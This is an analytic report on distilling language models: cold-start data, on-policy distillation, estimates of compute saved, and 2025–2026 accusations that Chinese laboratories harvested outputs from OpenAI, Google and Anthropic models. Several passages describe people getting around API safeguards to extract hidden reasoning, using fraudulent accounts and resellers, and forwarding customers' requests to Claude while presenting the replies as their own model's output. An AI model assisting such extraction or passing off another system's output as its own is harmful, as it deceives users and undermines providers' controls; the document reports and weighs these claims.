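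Developers call these first examples cold-start data. DeepSeek gave its base model thousands of them before the main reinforcement learning for R1, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own paper. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) says they were meant to prevent instability early in training. Cold-start data doesn't have to come from a foreign model. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), traces DeepSeek's examples to R1-Zero, an earlier DeepSeek model, and gives a higher count of over 100,000.

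DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without any example answers. The model reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. Beren takes this as proof that a laboratory can manage without a teacher model. He argues that, in the worst case, it can sample many attempts, fine-tune the model on the best ones and repeat, though this wastes compute. He also thinks a lack of early successes is rarely what holds reinforcement learning back. If he is right, cold-start data lets a developer skip the slow early stage of training, but most of the compute is still needed.

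An experiment at Thinking Machines suggests that a teacher can replace much more than the beginning of training. Researchers trained a small model by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than ten steps. The researchers think reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for a strategy, so a student that is given the finished strategy can skip the intermediate ones. But the experiment used the probabilities that the teacher assigned to the student's own writing, which few developers can get from a foreign company's closed model.

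### On-policy distillation

A weakness of training on a teacher's text is that the student learns only from situations the teacher got into. Once the student makes a mistake the teacher would never make, it has no example of how to recover, and further mistakes follow. Song and Zheng cite a theoretical result that, in the worst case, the accumulated effect of small errors grows with the square of the task's length, so doubling the length could quadruple the effect.

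On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write and the teacher score. The student answers a prompt. The teacher reads the answer and reports how probable it would have found each token at that point. The training procedure gives token yₜ the score

Aₜ = log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

and makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.01, the score is −3.9. If the figures were 0.2 and 0.6, it is +1.1. Averaged over the student's writing, this reduces the *reverse* KL divergence, which penalises the student for putting probability on tokens the teacher considers unlikely.

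In an example from Thinking Machines, the student treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and doesn't account for melting. The teacher's scores penalise the phrases where the reasoning went wrong, but not the wrong final answer, because it follows from what came before. Ordinary reinforcement learning would mark the whole attempt as wrong, and the student would need many attempts to learn where the error lay.

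The method takes little compute because the teacher only has to process the student's text, in a single pass. But it needs the teacher's probabilities for text it didn't generate, so the developer has to own the teacher or download an open-weight one. Other methods work with teachers that return only text. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes one that used OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat as the teacher. The researchers trained another model to tell the teacher's replies from the student's, and rewarded the student when its replies looked like the teacher's. Another method compares replies from both to write a marking scheme for each prompt. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that, unlike fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, these methods give feedback on what the student has just written. But they give one reward for a whole reply,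 so they lose the token-by-token detail.

Several leading Chinese models now use distillation with many teachers. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among them. In the version Ma and colleagues describe, the developer makes several copies of its own model, trains each by reinforcement learning in one field, and then distils these specialists into a single student. The word "distillation" in a technical report therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the teacher was foreign. The compute used to train such specialists also counts toward the developer's own total.

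It is unclear how much a developer loses by having only text. In a comparison by Ma and colleagues, fine-tuning on the specialists' text recovered 82 per cent of the specialists' improvement, compared with 94 per cent for on-policy distillation. But *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites other researchers who found that well-tuned training on teacher text did just as well.

### What a student fails to learn

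Smaller students learn less from their teachers. Song and Zheng describe a pretraining study in which students of a fixed size, with a fixed amount of training, improved as their teachers got better, but only up to a point, after which better teachers produced worse students. More training for the student moved that point, so the limit depends on the student's compute as well as its size. Distillation can still be a small model's best option. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's finding that small models trained by reinforcement learning "may not even achieve the performance of distillation".

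A smaller, weaker model is often the better teacher. Guha and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with QwQ-32B, a smaller Alibaba model that does worse on most of their tests and trailed R1 by 23 points on one set of science problems. Students trained on QwQ-32B's outputs still scored about two points higher on average than those trained on R1's. Lambert reports that the teams behind the leading fully open datasets have struggled to switch to stronger teachers, and that the best teacher is often a surprising, smaller model. These findings weaken the assumption that a capable student must have been trained on the outputs of the most advanced American model of its day, since its teacher may have been an open-weight model.

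On-policy distillation can also fail more severely. When Ma and colleagues replaced the teacher, their own mathematics specialist, with a much larger model from the same Qwen family, the student scored lower in mathematics than it had with the specialist. With one variant of the loss, it ended up solving almost no problems. The larger model's habits were so different from the student's that it assigned low probability to most of what the student wrote and gave little guidance about what to write instead.

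Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found that a teacher also needs capabilities the student hasn't already acquired. They took a small model that had improved through reinforcement learning and distilled into it a larger model from the same family, which scored slightly higher but had not had that extra training. The student fell back to about its level before reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues made distillation work for some pairs of models that had failed by first fine-tuning the student on the teacher's text, which made the two models' outputs more similar.

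Hidden reasoning is a bigger obstacle for developers that use closed models. If the provider shows only the final answer, the student trains on the result of the search but not the steps that led to it. It may then copy the teacher's confident style without its competence. Lambert considers such data very hard to train on and says developers get around the intended behaviour of the API to extract the reasoning. Developers can still use the final answer to check the student's own attempts, but the student then has to do the search itself.

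A teacher's examples are only a start for skills that take long trial and error to learn. An agent that repairs a large program may take hundreds of steps, each of which changes what it sees next. If each step carries a 1 per cent chance of an error it can't recover from, it will complete 100 steps 37 per cent of the time and 500 steps less than 1 per cent of the time, so it has to practise recovering from its own errors. Li and colleagues found that the teacher's scores became less reliable as the student's text grew longer, so on-policy distillation helps less here than its design suggests. Interconnects notes that generating attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and that another model's attempts can't replace them. Lambert concludes that distillation matters less than it did, because reinforcement learning now contributes a larger share of a model's final performance.

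### How a student can surpass its teacher

A student that copied everything its teacher wrote, mistakes included, would at best equal the teacher, but developers can do better by selecting which outputs to train on. If a teacher solves each problem in a set half the time, 16 attempts per problem will almost certainly produce at least one correct solution to each. A student trained only on the correct solutions learns from better work than the teacher usually produces. DeepSeek did this with an intermediate version of R1, keeping 600,000 of its reasoning samples and discarding those with wrong answers. The benefit may be modest, because Guha and colleagues gained nothing from filtering.

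A student model can also combine the skills of several teachers. To train Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, Ma and colleagues used specialist models in mathematics, programming, tool use and other fields as teachers. The student beat the relevant specialist on five of seven tests, though never by more than two points, and no single specialist was as good across the whole range. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that the student matched or exceeded the best teacher in most fields.

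Larger advances come from training the student further after it has learned from the teacher. Ma and colleagues trained new specialists in mathematics and instruction following from their distilled student, and these outscored the first generation. A laboratory could do the same after learning from a foreign model, so a model that beats its alleged teacher may still have learned from it. But further reinforcement learning uses the developer's own compute. If a model is far ahead of every teacher its developer could have used, the analyst should expect the developer's declared compute total to include a correspondingly large amount of training.

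## How large the saving is

Training on a stronger model's outputs seems to reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance on reasoning tasks in several subjects by a factor of about 2 to 5. The factor can exceed 10 in a single subject such as competition mathematics, and is close to 1 for skills that the teacher's outputs don't cover. Most of the evidence comes from student models far smaller than frontier models, so applying it to frontier models requires extrapolation.

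### From copying style to copying reasoning

Early experiments were discouraging. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models of up to 13 billion parameters on replies from ChatGPT. Human raters found the models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's. But on more targeted tests, the models closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT, except on tasks that the replies covered heavily. They had learned ChatGPT's fluent style but not its knowledge, and the researchers concluded that developers would gain more by building better base models.

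Distillation works better now, mainly because the training text contains reasoning. According to Guha and colleagues, it became possible to train small reasoning models on the traces of larger ones because users can read the traces of models such as R1 and QwQ. The datasets have also grown, from at most 150 million tokens in the 2023 experiments to about 4.3 billion in the one DeepSeek made with R1. Students now start from stronger base models, which already have much of the knowledge that the traces draw on.

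### DeepSeek's students

DeepSeek's dataset contains 804,745 examples with an average length of 5,355 tokens, and three-quarters of them are mathematics or programming. DeepSeek used it to fine-tune four of Alibaba's Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models. The training made two or three passes through the examples and included no reinforcement learning.

The table shows the percentage of problems that the Qwen students from *DeepSeek-R1* solve in a single attempt. AIME is the American mathematics competition with whole-number answers, and MATH-500 is a set of mostly easier problems. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

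| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
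| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Larger students do better, but how much better depends on the test. The 7-billion-parameter student gets 95 per cent of R1's score on MATH-500 but only 57 per cent on LiveCodeBench. Most of these models score above 90 on MATH-500, so a small student can look almost equal on that test to a model that took far more compute. The 7-billion-parameter student solves six times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but does slightly worse on the science questions, which depend more on stored knowledge.

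Epoch AI says these student models learned from R1's probabilities, but DeepSeek says it used ordinary fine-tuning on text that R1 had generated. A foreign customer could therefore repeat the method with any closed model whose traces it could collect.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning

To find out whether the students needed a teacher, DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone. The run lasted more than 10,000 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, so the model made over 5 million attempts. It scored lower than the distilled student on every test, by 26 points on AIME and 17 on LiveCodeBench.

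The distilled student probably took less compute to train as well. For a model this size, two or three passes through 4.3 billion tokens take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. If the attempts in the other run averaged 5,000 tokens, generating them and training on them took about 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

These figures don't give a compute-equivalent gain, because DeepSeek didn't continue the reinforcement learning until the two models were equal. Comparing students of different sizes gives a rough estimate. The 14-billion-parameter student beat the 32-billion-parameter model trained without a teacher on all four tests. If Alibaba pretrained both on the same amount of text, the smaller one took 2.3 times less compute, so distillation was worth at least a factor of 2.3. The 7-billion-parameter student did better than the model without a teacher in mathematics, so the factor there was above 4.6, but it did worse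 in science and programming, where the factor was below 4.6. The 1.5-billion-parameter student did worse even in mathematics, which sets an upper limit of about 21.

The estimate for mathematics is probably too high, because DeepSeek built its two smallest students on versions of Qwen that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. The reinforcement learning run may also have been weaker than it needed to be. In tests by Guha and colleagues, Alibaba's later QwQ-32B scored 8 points below R1 on GPQA Diamond, and DeepSeek's distilled student of the same size scored 9 points below R1. If Alibaba achieved that score mainly through reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's comparison exaggerates the benefit of a teacher.

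### Choosing better examples

The gain also depends on how well the developer chooses its examples. OpenThoughts, the project behind the experiments of Guha and colleagues, trained a series of students with 7 billion parameters. The first learned from 17,000 examples and solved 14.3 per cent of the AIME 2024 problems. The score rose to 29.3 per cent with 114,000 examples, 60.7 per cent with about a million, and 69.0 per cent with 1.2 million. The last dataset was only slightly larger than the one before, so most of the final improvement must have come from better questions and a better teacher.

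To find those improvements, the researchers changed one step of the process at a time. In each experiment they fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 31,600 examples and measured its average score on eight tests. Questions from the two best programming sources produced a score about five points higher than questions from 16 sources. Choosing the hardest programming questions, or the mathematics questions with the longest answers, raised scores by another four to six points compared with choosing at random.

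The final OpenThoughts student beat DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size by an average of 12.4 points across 12 tests. The two had different base models and teachers, so the training examples may not account for the whole difference. The OpenThoughts student also had the best average among openly documented models of its size, including some whose developers had used reinforcement learning. Training on a teacher's text can therefore produce better results than DeepSeek reported in January 2025.

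Training on traces in mathematics, programming and science made the OpenThoughts student much better at problems of those kinds, but not at recalling specialised facts. It scored 10.2 per cent on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Six of the eight other models in the comparison did better, including some with much lower average scores.

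### Whose compute the student saves

*Distillation Scaling Laws*, an Apple study by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), gives the clearest account of when distillation saves compute during pretraining. The researchers trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned from the teachers' full probabilities. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts a student's performance from its size, the amount of text and the quality of its teacher, accurate to about 1 per cent.

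Whether distillation saves anything depends on whose compute the analyst counts. With the usual rule of thumb, the total is

total FLOP ≈ 6·S·D + a·(2·T·D) + b·(6·T·E)

where S and T are the numbers of parameters in the student and the teacher, D is the number of tokens the student learns from, and E is the number the teacher learned from. The first term is the student's own training. The second is the compute the teacher uses to produce its probabilities, and the third is the teacher's training. Setting a or b to 1 includes that cost, and setting it to 0 leaves it out.

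When Busbridge and colleagues counted the compute used to train a teacher for a single student, distillation always gave a worse result than ordinary training with the same total compute. Distillation was more efficient only if the teacher already existed or had other uses. A developer that queries a foreign model has the most favourable case, because the provider supplies the compute to train and run the teacher, so a and b are 0 in the developer's own accounts.

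Even then, ordinary pretraining does at least as well once the student's compute passes a threshold, which rises with the student's size. A developer with plenty of compute should therefore gain less from distillation in pretraining than one with little. However, this result is about predicting ordinary English text, and the researchers didn't test whether a student learns to reason from traces, so an analyst can't use it to estimate how much Moonshot or MiniMax gained from Claude's answers.

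### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI attempted a broader estimate in April 2026. It began with DeepSeek's Qwen students and found that distillation had reduced the pretraining compute needed by several times on GPQA Diamond and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. It considers such a large difference between two tests suspicious and doesn't treat either figure as a measure of general capability.

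The MATH figure is far above the limit of 21 from the comparison with reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that it includes the benefit of reasoning. A model that writes a long trace before it answers will usually beat an ordinary model of the same size on mathematics, whether it learned to reason from a teacher or from its own attempts. This benefit can't explain a capability gap measured against o1, because o1 reasons too. To explain such a gap, the analyst needs to know how much better the student is than a reasoning model whose developer had no foreign teacher.

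For a broad set of tests, Epoch AI relies on two other cases. One is Lambert's Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on six times fewer tokens, and so with about six times less training compute. Its developers had made other improvements besides distillation, so Epoch AI treats six as an upper limit on the saving from distillation. That is correct only if the rival models had no teachers. If they did, the factor is a comparison between distilled models and is weak evidence about a model trained without a teacher. The token count also leaves out the compute Lambert's team used to generate synthetic data.

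The other case is OpenAI's "mini" models. Judging by their speed, they may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, but the mini models often do worse on tests of factual recall. This is a favourable case for distillation, since OpenAI owns the teacher model and can read its probabilities and hidden reasoning.

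From this evidence Epoch AI concludes, with little confidence, that distillation can reduce compute several-fold while keeping about 95 per cent of the teacher's performance across many subjects. It expects much larger savings for developers that want only a few narrow skills. It doubts that distillation alone can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, and it would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities.

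### The case for reinforcement learning

Lambert considers distillation less important. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he describes a teacher's examples as the start of a long process in which the developer generates and filters more of its own data, then runs extensive reinforcement learning. The Zyphra researcher who thinks laboratories can manage without a teacher goes further and attributes the large advances to reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts.

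The best evidence for this view is R1-Zero, the DeepSeek model that learned to reason without being shown example answers. Over 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning, its score on AIME problems rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. R1, which had example answers and further training, reached only 79.8 per cent. An early version of R1 scored 59.0 per cent after learning from the cold-start examples, and reinforcement learning then raised its score to 74.0 per cent. In this case the examples mostly made the text more readable and improved the model's ability to follow instructions, while reinforcement learning produced most of the skill in mathematics.

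The R1-Zero run was also cheap. DeepSeek reports about 101,000 chip-hours for it, less than 4 per cent of the hours it reported for V3. This limits how much compute a teacher could have saved DeepSeek. Suppose that a share s of a developer's compute goes on work that a teacher's outputs can replace, and that they reduce the compute for this work by a factor k. The developer's total then falls by a factor of

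1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If the work a teacher can replace takes 4 per cent of training compute, removing all of it would reduce the total by a factor of only 1.04. If reinforcement learning takes half of the compute and a teacher cuts that half tenfold, the total falls by a factor of 1.8. To reduce the total by a factor of 4, a teacher would have to replace at least three-quarters of the compute, including much of the pretraining.

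A teacher can be worth more than this if the developer couldn't have reached the same score by reinforcement learning at a reasonable cost. That seems to have been the case for the smaller models. DeepSeek's method brought R1-Zero to 77.9 per cent on AIME, but the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached only 47.0 per cent after a similar number of steps. In earlier trials with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, DeepSeek saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. A developer whose base model is as strong as V3 therefore needs a teacher in mathematics much less than one with a weak base model does.

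R1-Zero is weaker evidence outside subjects with checkable answers. It scored 12.2 per cent on Aider-Polyglot, which tests a model's ability to edit code in several programming languages, compared with 53.3 for R1. On a test of following precise instructions, it scored 46.6 to R1's 83.3. R1 had further reinforcement learning, but it was also trained on about 200,000 examples in areas such as writing, translation and factual questions. DeepSeek took many of these from its own V3 model, and another developer could get similar material from a foreign one.

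It is also uncertain whether R1-Zero learned without a foreign teacher. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the web pages in V3's pretraining text included many answers written by OpenAI's models, and V3 may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek denies adding such text on purpose. To check whether reasoning could develop without exposure to earlier reasoning traces, it repeated the reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, before OpenAI announced o1. The resulting model solved 22.3 per cent of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's fine-tuned version.

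This shows that a model can improve its reasoning without having seen traces from o1, but it doesn't rule out help from the ordinary answers of earlier models. The 22.3 per cent is also far below the 55.5 per cent that DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size achieved, though that model had a newer base model.

Lambert and Epoch AI disagree less than they seem to. Lambert still expects distillation to help a developer entering a new field, such as the physics tested by the CritPt benchmark, on which the American laboratories are far ahead. The main uncertainty is whether a student's early advantage survives long reinforcement learning. Researchers could test this directly by fine-tuning one of two copies of a base model on a foreign model's outputs, then giving both copies the same reinforcement learning. If the copies ended up equal, distillation would have saved only the early steps.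 If the distilled copy stayed ahead, the several-fold estimate would be more plausible.

The gain also depends on what other data a developer has. Kevin Xu, a newsletter writer who visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories, argues in *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?* (2026) that independent companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distil because they lack good data. Alibaba and ByteDance can draw on data from their other businesses. One team told Xu that the data it had tried from Chinese vendors was poor. He offers no measurements, and he expects that losing access to American models would be only a temporary setback. But his account is a reason not to assume that every Chinese developer gains equally from distillation.

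### How many tokens, and how much compute

Anthropic attributes about 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax and 3.4 million to Moonshot. In Interconnects, Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The 16.4 million exchanges would then contain about 160 to 410 billion tokens, or 8 to 20 times the 20 billion his team used for supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3. Lambert thinks this much text could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. The total depends heavily on the assumed length, and would be 88 billion tokens if the exchanges were only as long as DeepSeek's R1 examples.

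Generating even the larger amount takes little compute by the standards of model training. Anthropic doesn't disclose Claude's size, but suppose it uses 100 billion active parameters. By the rule of two operations per parameter, 400 billion tokens take

2 × (100 × 10⁹) × (400 × 10⁹) = 8 × 10²² FLOP

This is 2 per cent of R1's training compute. The share of chip time would be higher, because chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than when training a model. At a tenth of an H800's top speed, the work would take about 225,000 chip-hours, or 8 per cent of the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3.

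Adding the compute behind the teacher's output to the student's known compute hardly changes a capability gap. If DeepSeek had received all 400 billion tokens for R1, counting the compute used to generate them would have reduced R1's gap against o1 from 10 to 9.8. An analyst can't use this small correction to estimate how much the student gained.

The gain can be much larger than 2 per cent because most of the compute behind a teacher's answers went into training the teacher, which the provider does once, however many customers it has. Generating the answers afterwards takes far less. DeepSeek reports using 101,000 chip-hours to train R1-Zero to reason, but only 5,000 to create the fine-tuning datasets. At the rent of $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumes, the datasets cost $10,000.

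The student doesn't need much text either, since it learned language, facts and many problem-solving methods in pretraining. The traces train it to use them at greater length and more carefully. DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens amount to only 0.03 per cent of V3's pretraining text. If the comparison at 32 billion parameters is a guide, a model similar to V3 fine-tuned on those tokens could compete with R1 on mathematics at less than half the price of doing the search itself.

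### Were DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible?

Anthropic attributes far fewer exchanges to DeepSeek, about 150,000, and Lambert expects them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's models. But by his assumption about the length of each exchange, they would contain 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, and Epoch AI says about 4 billion were enough to distil R1. If both estimates are right, DeepSeek may have collected almost enough text from Claude to distil a reasoning model.

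The two claims are compatible because they concern different student models. The small models trained on the 4 billion tokens had little ability to reason beforehand. DeepSeek already had R1 and the 800,000 examples it had made with R1, so another few billion tokens of general reasoning would have added much less.

The number of tokens also overstates how useful the exchanges were. DeepSeek's R1 dataset contains over five times as many examples, and DeepSeek kept only correct answers to its reasoning problems. The exchanges with Claude had several purposes, including grading and finding acceptable replies to politically sensitive questions. A long exchange may also consist mostly of the customer's text. If DeepSeek had used each exchange to grade one attempt in reinforcement learning, it would have graded about 3 per cent of the attempts R1-Zero made.

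In the OpenThoughts experiments, the student trained on 114,000 examples, close to DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, solved less than half as many AIME problems as the student trained on 1.2 million. This suggests that a dataset of this size gives a weak model a useful start but is not much help to a developer whose model already solves 80 per cent of the problems.

"Negligible" therefore reasonably describes the likely effect on a broad index such as the ECI, but it may be wrong for a single skill. Lambert himself says that a small amount of data from the best model can produce a very large improvement in an area where a laboratory has no training process of its own. To judge whether 150,000 exchanges mattered, an analyst has to know what they were about.

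### A range for each breadth of capability

The saving factor varies by test, so the table gives separate ranges. Each range compares a student with a reasoning model that a competent developer trained without a foreign teacher.

| Breadth of capability | Compute-equivalent gain | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| One subject with checkable answers | 5 to 20 | DeepSeek's smaller students in mathematics |
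| Reasoning in several subjects | 2 to 5 | DeepSeek's students in science and programming |
| A broad index such as the ECI | 1.5 to 5 | Epoch AI's estimate and the limits on replacing reinforcement learning |
| Skills missing from the teacher's outputs | About 1 | The 2023 imitation experiments |

For a broad index, the lower end of the range applies to a developer with a strong base model that does its own reinforcement learning well. The upper end applies to one with a weaker base model, good access to reasoning traces and the skill to choose examples. A factor of 10 is possible, but claiming it would need specific evidence, such as evidence that the developer had a very large collection of traces covering most of the subjects in the index.

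The ranges are least reliable for long agentic tasks, because the experiments behind them used mostly self-contained problems. DeepSeek's student models also learned from complete reasoning traces, so a developer that gets only final answers from a closed model should expect a gain near the bottom of each range, unless it finds a way to recover the hidden reasoning.

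## Weighing the accusations and access records of 2025 and 2026

American companies and officials have published detailed figures on how often Chinese laboratories queried American models, but much less on what the laboratories did with the replies. No accuser has published a measurement of how much the replies improved a particular Chinese model. To judge whether distillation explains a capability gap, an analyst should therefore split each accusation into separate claims and check the evidence for each.

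### Four questions

Access records can show that a laboratory had access to the alleged teacher model if an account's payments, network addresses or requests identify who is behind it. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Chinese laboratories typically reach it through resellers, which open accounts under false identities and pass on requests from many customers. A network address that leads back to a reseller doesn't show which customer sent the request.

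A provider can count exchanges to judge whether a laboratory collected outputs at scale, but it has to separate the laboratory's requests from those of other customers of any reseller it used. It also has to tell data collection from ordinary use, such as an engineer asking for help with code. Some laboratories buy logs of other people's conversations with a model. The provider's records then show only those people's use, so finding no suspicious access by a laboratory doesn't rule out that it obtained outputs.

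Providers can't see whether a laboratory trained on their models' outputs, because training takes place on the laboratory's own machines. They mostly infer it from the form of the requests, for example when thousands of accounts ask for step-by-step reasoning in the same format.

A direct test of whether training on foreign outputs accounts for the model's capability requires a second version, trained in the same way but without those outputs. Only the developer could make one. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the result depends partly on how many outputs the developer obtained and partly on how much compute it had to train the student model, so the number of exchanges alone isn't enough to determine whether the training accounts for the capability.

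The evidence on each question can be documented, detailed or asserted. It is documented if people other than the accuser can check it. It is detailed if the accuser publishes figures and grounds but withholds the underlying records, and asserted if the accuser publishes only its conclusion.

### OpenAI's case against DeepSeek

The first major accusation followed the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. Bloomberg reported that in autumn 2024 Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed were linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, and that Microsoft had told OpenAI. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation, which it suspected was by DeepSeek. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, went further, saying on Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

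None of them published that evidence. OpenAI and Microsoft didn't disclose how many accounts or exchanges were involved, which models the accounts had used, or what linked them to DeepSeek. The traffic came that autumn, a few months before R1, so distillation was plausible, but it could also have come from DeepSeek engineers comparing their own models with OpenAI's.

In April 2025 the US House of Representatives' committee on competition with China published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. The report also repeated allegations about undeclared chips. Its most useful new evidence on distillation was a statement in which OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had got around safeguards to extract reasoning from its models, and had used the models to grade answers and to filter and transform training data. This was more specific than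 the January claims because the alleged uses are part of model development. But the statement included no counts or records, and the committee was relying on the company that had made the original accusation.

DeepSeek gave its fullest reply in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. In exchanges with the referees, its researchers denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall, a referee who worked at Hugging Face, told *Nature* that he couldn't be certain the denial was true, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the method suggested that DeepSeek hadn't needed OpenAI's examples.

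Peer review made DeepSeek describe its training in more detail, but referees don't inspect a company's servers. DeepSeek's denial is also narrower than the accusation, since the company could have used OpenAI's models to grade answers without training R1 on any of their reasoning.

OpenAI raised the subject again in a February 2026 memo to Congress, claiming that DeepSeek employees "developed code to access U.S. AI models" and obtain their outputs, as quoted by Just Security. That suggests an organised effort, since people who occasionally consult a chatbot don't need such code. The memo also accused DeepSeek of disguising its methods, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Google reported the same month that one campaign had sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, and it blamed companies and researchers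 seeking a competitive edge.

After a year of accusations, OpenAI had described the alleged conduct in more detail but had not given outsiders a way to check it. The claim that DeepSeek used OpenAI's models to train R1 is plausible but remains publicly unproven.

### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic has published far more figures than OpenAI. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* describes a June letter to two senators in which Anthropic accused Alibaba. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February and gives counts for five of them.

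| Laboratory | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Not known |
| Moonshot | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Not known |
| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 13 million | Not known |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | 640,000 |
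| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |

The two figures for Alibaba overlap and shouldn't be added. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges reported in the June letter took place in May or later, at least 122 million of the 151 million came after 5 June, an average of about 2.2 million a day. This fits Anthropic's statement that traffic peaked at nearly 3 million a day. Either Alibaba greatly increased its collection during the summer or Anthropic learned to recognise more of the accounts involved.

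The 150,000 DeepSeek exchanges disclosed in February were probably too few to make much difference to the company's models, but Anthropic counted 80 times as many in two weeks of July. If each contained the 10,000 to 25,000 tokens that Lambert assumes, they held 120 to 300 billion tokens. The July exchanges could matter for models that DeepSeek finished after July 2026, but not for R1 or V3, which were finished earlier.

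### Who was behind the accounts

Anthropic says it attributes the campaigns to particular laboratories with high confidence, and it explained why in general terms in its February post. It compared network addresses, request metadata (technical information sent with each request) and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms.

Anthropic used metadata to trace some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek, and it matched metadata from others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. These links are stronger evidence than a shared network address, which may belong to a reseller with hundreds of customers. They can't by themselves prove that either company ordered the work, but hundreds of coordinated accounts are hard to explain as a few employees acting on their own.

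The timing of MiniMax's campaign also matched the company's public product plans. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Such a large and rapid move suggests central control, although an ordinary customer might also switch to a better model.

According to the September report, some accounts in the pools that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the laboratories relied on the same resellers. Anthropic says it found this overlap but doesn't explain how it divided the exchanges among the laboratories. If it assigned a whole pool to its largest user, Alibaba's count would be too high and the others' counts too low.

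### What an exchange count includes

Even a correctly attributed exchange isn't necessarily a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help with its development infrastructure and research into model design. This could have helped Alibaba build better models by saving its engineers time, but that isn't distillation.

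A single task can also generate many exchanges. An agent that repairs a program may send a new request after each step, so 100 steps produce 100 exchanges. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, puts fine-tuning datasets at around a million prompts. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are about 150 times that number, but at 100 exchanges per task they would come to about 1.5 million tasks, a large but believable dataset.

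In the September report, Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's replies as their own models' output. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Requests that a laboratory forwarded but didn't save would add to the exchange count without contributing to its model.

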